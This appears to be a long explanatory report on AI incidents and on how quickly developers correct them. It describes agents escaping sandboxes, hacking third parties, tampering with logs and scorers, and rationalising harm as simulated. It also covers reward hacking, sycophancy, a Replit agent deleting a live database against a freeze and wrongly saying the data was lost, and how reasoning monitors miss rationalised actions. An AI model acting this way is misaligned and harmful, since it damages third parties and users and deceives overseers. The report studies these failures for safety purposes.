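Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behaviour rather than the company's. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the channel between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it, partly by trying to tamper with logs.

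OpenAI's account gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes agents that already had an answer but doubted it would count. The emphasis affects the remedy, because hiding solutions does little to stop an agent that has already found one and is targeting the scorer.

Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered 26 June to 13 July. The late-May observation fell outside that period, so the explanation of why it went no further comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also relied on the company's technical report to describe several signs that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on.

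### What training had already taught

Wiping the server removed the agents' notes, but the habit of leaving them was probably in the weights by then. OpenAI had trained the model mainly responsible for the attack during the weeks when the first channel was open. The company later reviewed its training runs and found rare cases in which agents had improvised ways to communicate and training had reinforced this behavior.

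In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring program has a flaw, the highest-scoring attempt may be a cheat, which developers call reward hacking. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a high reward, so training made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that cheating and probing outside the limits of the task both became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

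March's code copies people who are right more often, but reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong. Training on the agents' experience had taught the model bad behavior long before the company drew a lesson from that experience.

OpenAI is changing its training to address this directly. It is adding scores for how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and rewards for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. It is also building training environments, tasks with an automatic score, that teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, including other agents. The August reports describe these changes as work in progress and contain no test of a retrained model, so they can't show that the failure has become less likely.

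The evidence for two other corrections is better, though preliminary. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents attack infrastructure outside their task. The harness (the software that gives a model its tools, permissions and limits) and system prompt of its public products could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of that seen with the plainer prompts used in research. The agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations did not have this protection, which its customers had all along.

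OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. It estimates that the current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. However, for its review of old transcripts, the company improved its monitors using kinds of behaviour it already knew about. If the current system includes those improvements, the estimate is an optimistic guide to how well it would detect new kinds of behaviour.

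### A rival's disclosure

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review prompted by OpenAI's (2026) disclosure on 21 July. The review began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day, staff had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

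Anthropic had held some of this evidence for about three months, but it found the incidents within three days of learning that OpenAI's agents had done something similar. Only six of 141,006 runs were involved. Before July, the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six. OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to review all the transcripts.

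Anthropic's search still missed one incident. The company had looked at runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and it relied on an AI agent to find those runs. In August, while assembling transcripts for an independent review by METR, staff came across another set of runs with internet access and found a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, instead of starting from a list of runs that it thought were exposed. The scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude examined those more closely. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's experience is a reason to treat METR's result as provisional.

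All this depended on OpenAI's decision to publish, which a legal duty to report would have taken out of its hands.

### Anthropic's first reading and its second

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with the partner that built the evaluations. In their written reasoning, the models often described the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

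Anthropic also listed differences from OpenAI's case. Its models had used an open connection rather than breaking out through an unknown flaw, and the newest of them had stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. Safety researchers use the term "distancing through differencing" for using such differences to set aside the lesson of someone else's accident. Anthropic's list partly fits this description, although the company had searched its records because of OpenAI's accident and urged other developers to do the same.

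In September Anthropic revised its view and found two faults in the models themselves. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they would risk harm to finish a task. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a real public site while maintaining in its reasoning that its environment was simulated.

Anthropic showed each piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had seen during the incident to a fresh copy of the same model, without the rest of the transcript. The fresh copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, so the model was able to recognise the real internet. During the incident, however, it had clearly read the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

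A further experiment tested whether the model's stated belief drove its behaviour. Staff replayed the transcript from just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model admitted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. If the model had acted because of a sincere mistake about its surroundings, correcting the mistake should have changed what it did. The model stopped using its original route only when told explicitly that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

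The encouraging case from July also turned out to be weak evidence. Anthropic had treated one transcript, in which its newest model stopped its attack, as a sign that newer models behave better. When staff replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been luck.

The UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain this incident. As of September, Anthropic had not yet analysed the transcripts.

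The two interpretations call for different fixes. If the set-up was at fault, it is enough to isolate the sandbox properly and check that the isolation works. Anthropic still believes this would have prevented all four incidents. But the model would still have the same tendencies the next time someone made a mistake in a set-up. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. If it had stopped investigating in July, it would have learned only the easier lesson, that the set-up needed fixing.

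Some of the operational lessons were still useful. Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If someone misconfigures the network, the description becomes false, but the instruction still applies. Anthropic also asks partners to confirm that each task has a solution.

Giving agents a working way to abandon a task would also help. In the January incident, an early version of the model Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon a task that had become impossible, but an error in the harness prevented it. In replays of another incident, Anthropic told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty. Every time, the model ended the task within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

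### How a lesson reaches the weights

A developer can put a lesson in an agent's context, the text it has before it during a task, but the lesson's effect may not last. During its replays, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of cases when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% when one turn of its own work followed, and 40% when three turns did. The reminder arrived in the middle of an attack, so the same words might work better at the start of a task. Still, three turns were enough to undo much of the effect, and these runs lasted for hundreds of turns or more.

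To change how a model behaves without a reminder, the developer has to change the weights, and for that it has to change what training rewards. Anthropic's process has roughly four steps:

1. Find the training environments that reward the wrong thing. Automated monitors review environments before and during training, and a person decides whether each warning is justified.
2. Repair the task or its scoring, or remove the environment.
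3. Train again from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, that predates the bad habit, or apply the repair to the next model.
4. Test the new model in situations like the one in which the old one failed.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a problem that staff caught and corrected quickly in February. While training a model called Mythos Preview, they noticed it writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to raise its honesty score by adding many disclaimers. Staff went back to a checkpoint from before it learned these habits and changed the training environments so that it would not learn them again. Because they caught the problem early, they lost only three days of training. With an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7, the company had not noticed reward hacking until late in training.

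By spring the first step had become the bottleneck because teams were producing new environments faster than the monitoring system and its human reviewers could vet them, much as review limited the team in Wang's example. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and it resumed training on them only after they were repaired.

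Some flawed environments still got through, partly because reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The on-call staff at OpenAI made a similar judgement on 27 June. More monitoring would not have helped in either case, because the monitors had worked and people discounted the result.

To find out how much harm training on such environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that its models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. The model became strongly motivated to score well and willing to do damage for it. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Before this training, it did not go nearly as far. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, the model trained on the exploitable environments attacked in 38% of runs, while eight of Anthropic's production models, including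 Mythos 5, never did.

Because Anthropic could compare one model before and after, this is good evidence that faulty environments can cause such behaviour. It is weaker evidence of how much of the behaviour in July they caused, since no production model trains on such a high concentration of them. Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Milder forms of it appeared in about 2 to 3% of that model's training episodes and did not become more common as training went on. One would expect them to become more common if the environments had been steadily rewarding such reasoning.

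Anthropic also had early versions of some training environments that make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving the environments out a mistake, made partly because it wrongly suspected that they were making the model lazy.

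A later experiment supports the change of mind. Staff went back to a checkpoint from halfway through Mythos 5's training and continued training from there with more of these environments. They then measured biased reasoning in simulated scenarios on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The checkpoint averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with the extra environments about 2.8. Another AI model did the scoring, and each version had only 60 runs. But the released model and the version with extra environments were trained from the same checkpoint, so the comparison is fairer than one between different models.

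### Successors and the model they replaced

For the last step, Anthropic built simulations of the incidents and ran them on eight models. One was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to obtain hidden information that it can reach only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Another simulation gave the agents ordinary technical work that they could not finish without going outside their sandbox. The table lists the models roughly from older to newer.

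| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag runs | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful action much less often than Mythos 5, and the difference is far too large to be chance. But Mythos 5 was unusually bad on this test, and the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 took such action less often than either successor. Even a score near 20% is not reassuring, because Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 each caused one of the four real incidents. The sandbox figures look more like progress from one generation to the next, although Sonnet 4.6 did worse there than Mythos 5, which Anthropic's text suggests was the worst.

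The simulations may exaggerate the danger or miss some of it. The program that runs them tries to provoke bad behaviour, which raises the rates. But Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. It is uncertain how they would act if they mistook the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

Replays of the real transcripts gave mixed results. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 held back every time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time and Mythos 5 only 23%. In a replay of a different incident, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Opus 4.6 did in about 85% of cases. A model can apparently do well on one version of a failure and badly on another.

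The investigation probably contributed little to the improvement. Opus 5 was already public when Anthropic issued its first report on 30 July. The company had not closely tracked biased reasoning across its training runs until it analysed the incidents, and it attributes the decline to earlier changes made for other reasons. The spring repairs are a likely cause, along with a wider range of environments that teach a model where to stop. The successors seem to have benefited from lessons about cheating that Anthropic learned before it knew its agents had broken into outside systems. Any lessons from the break-ins would appear in later models, which must now pass these simulations before release.

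Anthropic had already studied the incident and published its first findings when it ran the simulations, but Mythos 5's weights had not changed, and the model still took severely harmful action in four out of five runs. Repairing a training environment has no effect on a model that has finished training. The repair reaches users only when they move to the successor, and until then any protection has to come from the software and people around the old model.

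That protection is uneven. Anthropic's new monitors, which block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in tests. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When staff removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. This is a problem for OpenAI, which has made monitoring of written reasoning one of its main corrections. OpenAI's agents had stated openly in their reasoning what they were doing, but a model that rationalises its actions would be harder to catch this way.

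Some of Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards of its public models. At the end of August, the company was still working on safety practices for these partners.

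## How quickly corrections reach the products people use

Anthropic repaired its training environments too late for Mythos 5, which had already finished training. But developers have quicker ways to correct a product that people are already using. They can bring back an older model, edit the system prompt, remove a permission or repair the software that connects the model to its users. These changes can take hours, while changing what a model has learned often has to wait until the next model.

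Several developers have published enough dates to compare the two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) cover six faults in Claude and in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd verbal habit through several generations of models. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes faults in the coding agent of Cursor, a code editor, but gives no dates. For the coding platform Replit, whose agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, the information is spread across release notes, documentation and press reports.

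| Fault | First failure | Noticed | First fix | Final fix | What changed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | 27 April | 29 April | System prompt, then the whole model | All GPT-4o traffic in ChatGPT |
| Replit's agent deletes live data | By 18 July 2025 | By the customer, during the project | By 23 July | 8 June 2026 or later | Database permissions | New apps by default, older ones in stages |
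| Claude requests go to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Late August | 4 September | 18 September | Routing software | Anthropic's and Google's platforms by 16 September, Amazon's by 18 September |
| Claude inserts stray characters | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | 2 September | 2 September | Server settings | Anthropic's platform, the only one with the fault |
| Claude overlooks the likeliest words | 25 August 2025 | By 4 September | 4 September | 12 September or later | Word-selection software | One model at a time |
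| Claude Code reasons less by default | 4 March 2026 | Soon after | Notices to users, undated | 7 April | Default setting | All users |
| Claude Code forgets its reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Undated | 10 April | 10 April | Product software | Version 2.1.101 onwards |
| Claude Code keeps its text too short | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | 20 April | 20 April | System prompt | Version 2.1.116 onwards |
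| OpenAI's models mention goblins | November 2025 or earlier | November 2025 | March 2026 | None in a released model by 29 April 2026 | Personality option, prompt, training rewards and data | Prompt instruction in Codex only |
| Cursor's agent avoids risky edits | Undated | Undated, through monitoring | Undated | Undated | Training reward | Later versions of the model |

Known correction lags range from four days to more than ten months. Waymo's lag for one fault in its cars was 56 days. The table can't show what is typical, because companies choose which failures to explain. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not usually share this much technical detail. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, OpenAI explained the goblins only after it had published the code of its coding agent, Codex, which included an instruction not to mention them. Replit was responding to a customer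 who had been posting publicly about his project. The table also leaves out faults that nobody noticed and most of those that companies haven't managed to fix.

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for taking seven weeks to publish an explanation of the Claude Code faults, while users assumed they were causing the problem themselves.

### Most of the delay comes before the repair

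On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program seem frozen. Users soon reported that the agent seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible control so that people could raise the setting themselves, but most left it at medium. The company then restored the higher default for everyone, 34 days after lowering it, although this meant changing only one setting.

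In April, by contrast, Anthropic removed a harmful line from the system prompt after four days. Neither correction was technically difficult. Staff had chosen the lower default deliberately and had test results to support it, but by April they were already investigating complaints and testing the prompt line by line.

The routing fault of 2025 began on 5 August, when some requests to the model Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer texts. Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month and deployed a fix on 4 September. At first the fault affected only 0.8% of requests, but on 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed its traffic made it much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message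 sent to the wrong servers.

Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change. Its tests had missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. In the lag calculation, more failures could happen while waiting for enough reports than during the repair. Here Anthropic had reports, but found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

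Before OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Many people like being flattered, so the users' approval was a poor way to settle the testers' doubts. After the release, OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to recognise the problem and about two more to remove it.

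Users did much of the work of finding the faults in these cases, though they couldn't fix them. Anthropic says that user feedback and reproducible examples made it possible to find the Claude Code faults. Its staff had trouble reproducing one of them because two unrelated experiments interfered, and they missed it even when they tested external builds of the program. The company now wants more employees to use the same version as its customers.

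### What a quick fix leaves in place

Developers can change a model's behavior without retraining it by editing its system prompt, the text it reads before each conversation. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce GPT-4o's flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, and the rollback took about 24 hours. Speed mattered because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

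The rollback removed the faulty weights from use, along with any improvements in the update, but it did not fix the cause, which was in training. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Training the next update the same way would probably have caused the same problem.

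Any lasting lesson is in OpenAI's procedures. Within days of the rollback, the company said it would test for flattery before releases and let bad behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good. It was then too early for any evidence that these commitments work.

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, tried to correct Replit's agent with instructions while building an app with it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept changing code anyway and deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

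Replit responded by removing the permission. On 20 July its chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to separate the development database from the production database, which holds a published app's live data, as TechTarget reported. By 23 July the company was rolling this out, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's documentation now states that the agent cannot modify the production database. This is a much stronger correction than another warning because it protects the data even if the agent ignores its instructions.

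Keeping the development database separate from the live one does not make the agent better at respecting a freeze. SaaStr doubted that even Replit's planned discussion-only mode would enforce one. The agent can also still affect live data indirectly, because it may change the structure of the development database, and Replit applies the same changes to the live one when the owner publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval, so the last safeguard depends on the owner understanding the warning. For example, if the owner fails to confirm that a column has only been renamed, its data is lost.

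The agent had also told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described how to restore data, but Masad said the agent lacked access to the proper internal documents. On 1 August, two weeks after Lemkin's post about the deletion, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could now consult the company's documentation. This should help with questions the documentation answers, but the agent may still be confidently wrong about others.

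Lemkin told Fortune that he now knew to challenge the agent if it said it had deleted a database. He could apply this lesson without waiting for a release, but it protects only him and the people he tells.

Like a permission, a safety classifier blocks some actions without changing the model's tendencies. None of the corrections in the table relied on a classifier. The slowest correction to a model's weights was for a mostly harmless habit.

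After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. This did not seem alarming, but the pattern became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and staff traced it to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the reward tended to score answers to the same problem higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

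OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026. By those figures, this could have removed at most two-thirds of the goblin mentions. The rest appeared in ordinary responses, because training had spread the habit beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it. During training, goblin mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI also used its models' answers as examples for further training, and many of the examples for GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures.

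OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, trolls, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. By the end of April, about five months after the first clear sign, OpenAI was still relying on this instruction to restrain the habit in Codex. It also published a command that let users remove the instruction.

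When a fault is in a model's weights, the correction lag includes the time it takes to find the cause, wait for a training run that can still include the fix, and train, test and release the new model. A developer that finds the cause a week too late for one run may have to wait for the next generation of the model.

### Versions that a fix does not reach

A company that runs a model only in its own app can replace it for everyone, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Corrections can take longer when a company also sells the model through other companies' clouds. Anthropic began deploying its routing fix on 4 September 2025, and the rollout took 12 days on its own platform and Google's, and 14 on Amazon's. The extra two days made little difference because the fault had never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform. Corrections to software on users'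 own computers don't take effect until the software is updated. Anthropic fixed Claude Code's forgetfulness in version 2.1.101, so anyone still running an older version presumably still had the fault.

Businesses that build their own products on a model usually reach it through an application programming interface (API), and many choose a fixed version because an unrequested update can break a working product. A business using an older fixed version of GPT-4o would not have received the flattering update. The three Claude Code faults did not affect customers who used the same models through the API, because Anthropic had changed the software around the models.

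But businesses that use a fixed version of a model also miss repairs to it. They don't benefit when the developer edits its own app's system prompt either, because they write their own prompts. A developer may even withdraw a model from its app but keep selling it through the API. The model then looks retired to the public, though people using other companies' products may still be talking to it without knowing.

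For anyone who stays on a faulty version until it is retired, the retirement date determines the correction lag. Suppose a developer fixes a fault five days after the first failure, and 90% of use moves to the new version immediately. The other 10% stays on the old version until the developer shuts it down, 180 days after the first failure. The average lag, weighted by use, is 22.5 days, and 18 of those days come from the customers who stayed on the old version. Retiring that version a month earlier would cut the average by three days, while producing the fix in half the time would cut it by just over two.

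Replit's separation of live and development data is reaching older apps slowly. The separation began as a beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. In December 2025, Replit made a new database system the default for all new apps (Replit, 2025). This system creates a separate production database automatically when the owner publishes an app whose development database contains data. On the old system, the owner has to switch this on. Replit is moving older apps to the new system automatically, but each one moves only when somebody opens it in the editor, so an app that runs unattended can stay on the old system for a long time.

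Some copied apps were more exposed because, on the old system, copying an app also copied its database connection. The original, the copy and the published versions of both all used one database. Replit shut these shared databases down on 8 June 2026, 325 days after Lemkin's post. Its documentation includes help for owners whose published apps stopped working or lost access to their data as a result.

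A developer that releases open weights can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, and changes to its own prompts and permissions don't affect models running on other people's machines. A fault can also carry over into products that other companies build on the weights. Cursor built its coding models Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the company Moonshot. If Moonshot found a fault in Kimi and published new weights, Composer would stay the same until Cursor rebuilt it on them or trained the fault out itself. Unlike Cursor, a small firm that runs a downloaded model unmodified probably can't train out a fault, but it can still limit what the model is allowed to do.

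### Repairs that cause new faults

The harmful line in Claude Code's system prompt was itself meant as a correction. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic told it to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests found no harm. After complaints came in, staff removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (an ablation) and used a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had been preparing the prompt for the newer model. The 3% comes from a single test, so it is a rough guide to what users lost, but it shows that the earlier tests were too narrow.

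A repair can also uncover an older fault. A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of one, and choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. In August 2025 engineers repaired what they took to be the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, and whether it did could depend on unrelated conditions, such as whether the engineers' debugging tools were on.

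Anthropic reversed the change for its Haiku 3.5 model on 4 September and, after further complaints, for Opus 3 on 12 September. It also reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it could not reproduce the fault there. It then replaced the shortcut with an exact method that was slightly less efficient. Nobody could have documented why the workaround had to stay, because nobody knew about the fault it protected users from.

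OpenAI's flattering update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, so testing each one separately would not have caught the problem. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to add longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the agent less intelligent. These precautions delay fixes, but they should also reduce the number that need correcting later.

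### Retraining every few hours

Cursor's Tab feature predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company retrains the model on users' choices, with 1.5 to 2 hours between steps. According to Jain, most other developers at the time released new models every few months.

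In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model scores best when it shows only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance. To calculate the next improvement, Cursor needs data on how the current weights behave, and it can get that data only by giving each new version to users.

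The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, its agent for editing code and running commands. Jackson and colleagues explain that each cycle turns billions of tokens of use into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests whether anything has become worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, as often as every five hours. When versions were compared among users, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. A rare but serious fault could still become more common without noticeably changing these averages.

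For frequent faults that the reward detects, this could greatly shorten the correction lag. If each attempt takes five hours and half of them work, the average lag in the earlier model is ten hours. Copies that learn alone would then do better only if each failed more than about once every eight hours. The comparison assumes that one or two cycles will remove a fault, which is optimistic because the rewards are noisy and Cursor needs large batches of data to make progress.

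Fast training can also teach the wrong thing quickly. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a bad score by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. This would have sharply reduced how much it edited, but staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. The five-hour cycle does not include the work people did to diagnose these faults and design the fixes.

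Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulated training, because real users who need to get something done will object. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher score means a better model. That condition matters, because ratings from real users probably helped make GPT-4o worse. Programming offers a better check than conversation, since code has to work. But Cursor usually receives feedback within an hour of an edit, and a security hole may go unnoticed for months, so an edit that introduces one can stay in the code and count as a success.

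Cursor's method collects evidence from people using the product, but the developer still does the learning. A programmer whose project Composer has damaged adds one small signal to an enormous batch, and doesn't decide what Cursor learns from it. If the hazard exists only in that project, the next version will probably handle it no better. Cursor has shortened its own learning cycle, which mainly helps users whose problems are common.

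That could change if Cursor tailors Composer to particular organisations or types of work, an idea it is exploring. Each model could then learn from the habits and objections of the customer's own programmers. The lessons would reach fewer copies of the model but would better suit the place where it works. Cursor would still choose the reward and run the training, so a customer who disagreed with a lesson could not delete it the way Codex users can delete the line about goblins.

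## Experiments with agents that keep their own lessons

Many coding agents can write a note about what went wrong and read it before the next task, so a programmer whose agent keeps making the same mistake in one project doesn't have to wait for the agent's developer to retrain it. The note doesn't change the model's weights, but it keeps the lesson in the project where the failure happened and can take effect within minutes. Agent memory is therefore the strongest evidence against the view that developers do nearly all the learning.

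Noah Shinn and colleagues published an early version, Reflexion, in 2023. After failing at a problem, the agent wrote notes on what it thought had gone wrong and read them before trying again. It lost the notes when it moved to another problem. With newer methods, agents carry lessons from one task to the next.

### How a failure becomes a rule

In most of these methods, a lesson goes through five steps:

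1. The harness saves what the agent did and saw during a task, and usually whether it succeeded.
2. A model reads this record and distils it into a short lesson that says what to do and when.
3. The harness stores the lesson, usually as text. Some systems also store working scripts, according to the survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026).
4. When a new task begins, the harness loads all the lessons, or those that seem most relevant, into the context.
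5. The agent decides whether a lesson applies, and then acts on it or fails to.

The second step involves a lot of guesswork, because the record shows that the agent failed but not which of its many actions was to blame. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated household. An agent had stored the rule that a task with a lamp ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The record behind this rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule, and it failed a task it could solve without any memory.

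Lee and colleagues examined 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that the same agent had solved three times out of three without memory. They used another AI model to look for the causes, and it traced 184 of the failures to a stored lesson. In 70 of them the lesson was wrong, in 41 the agent applied it to a situation it didn't fit, in 45 the agent misused a valid lesson, and in 28 it followed one lesson while overlooking a better one. The other 171 failures had no visible link to memory. Agents sometimes fail by chance, so some of these would probably have happened without memory too.

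### Does memory raise later success?

Lee and colleagues built a memory system, WikiTrace, that links each lesson to the record it came from. They prompt the agent to look up the record when a lesson is too vague to act on, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. They tested the system with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on five benchmarks, in three trials each. Every method used memory built from the same past runs and was tested on the same new tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100. The "unseen" tests differ more from the tasks used to build the memory than the "seen" ones do.

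| Tasks | No memory | Lessons only | Lessons linked to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, seen | 94.4 | 96.7 | 98.7 |
| Household tasks, unseen | 94.3 | 97.3 | 98.8 |
| Science experiments | 83.7 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| Minecraft crafting, seen | 72.3 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| Minecraft crafting, unseen | 56.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 |
| Retail customer service | 86.8 | 85.1 | 88.2 |
| Everyday apps | 75.4 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
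| Everyday apps, new applications | 72.7 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| Average | 79.5 | 87.0 | 90.2 |

Three older memory methods averaged between 80.3 and 81.7, barely better than no memory. WikiTrace's gain of almost 11 points is much larger, but more than half of it comes from the two crafting tests. In retail service, the gain was smaller than the usual variation between trials. Memory helped a lot with apps the agent had encountered before and only a little with new ones. It seems to help most when the agent lacks a fact about its surroundings that will be useful again, such as the format of a command.

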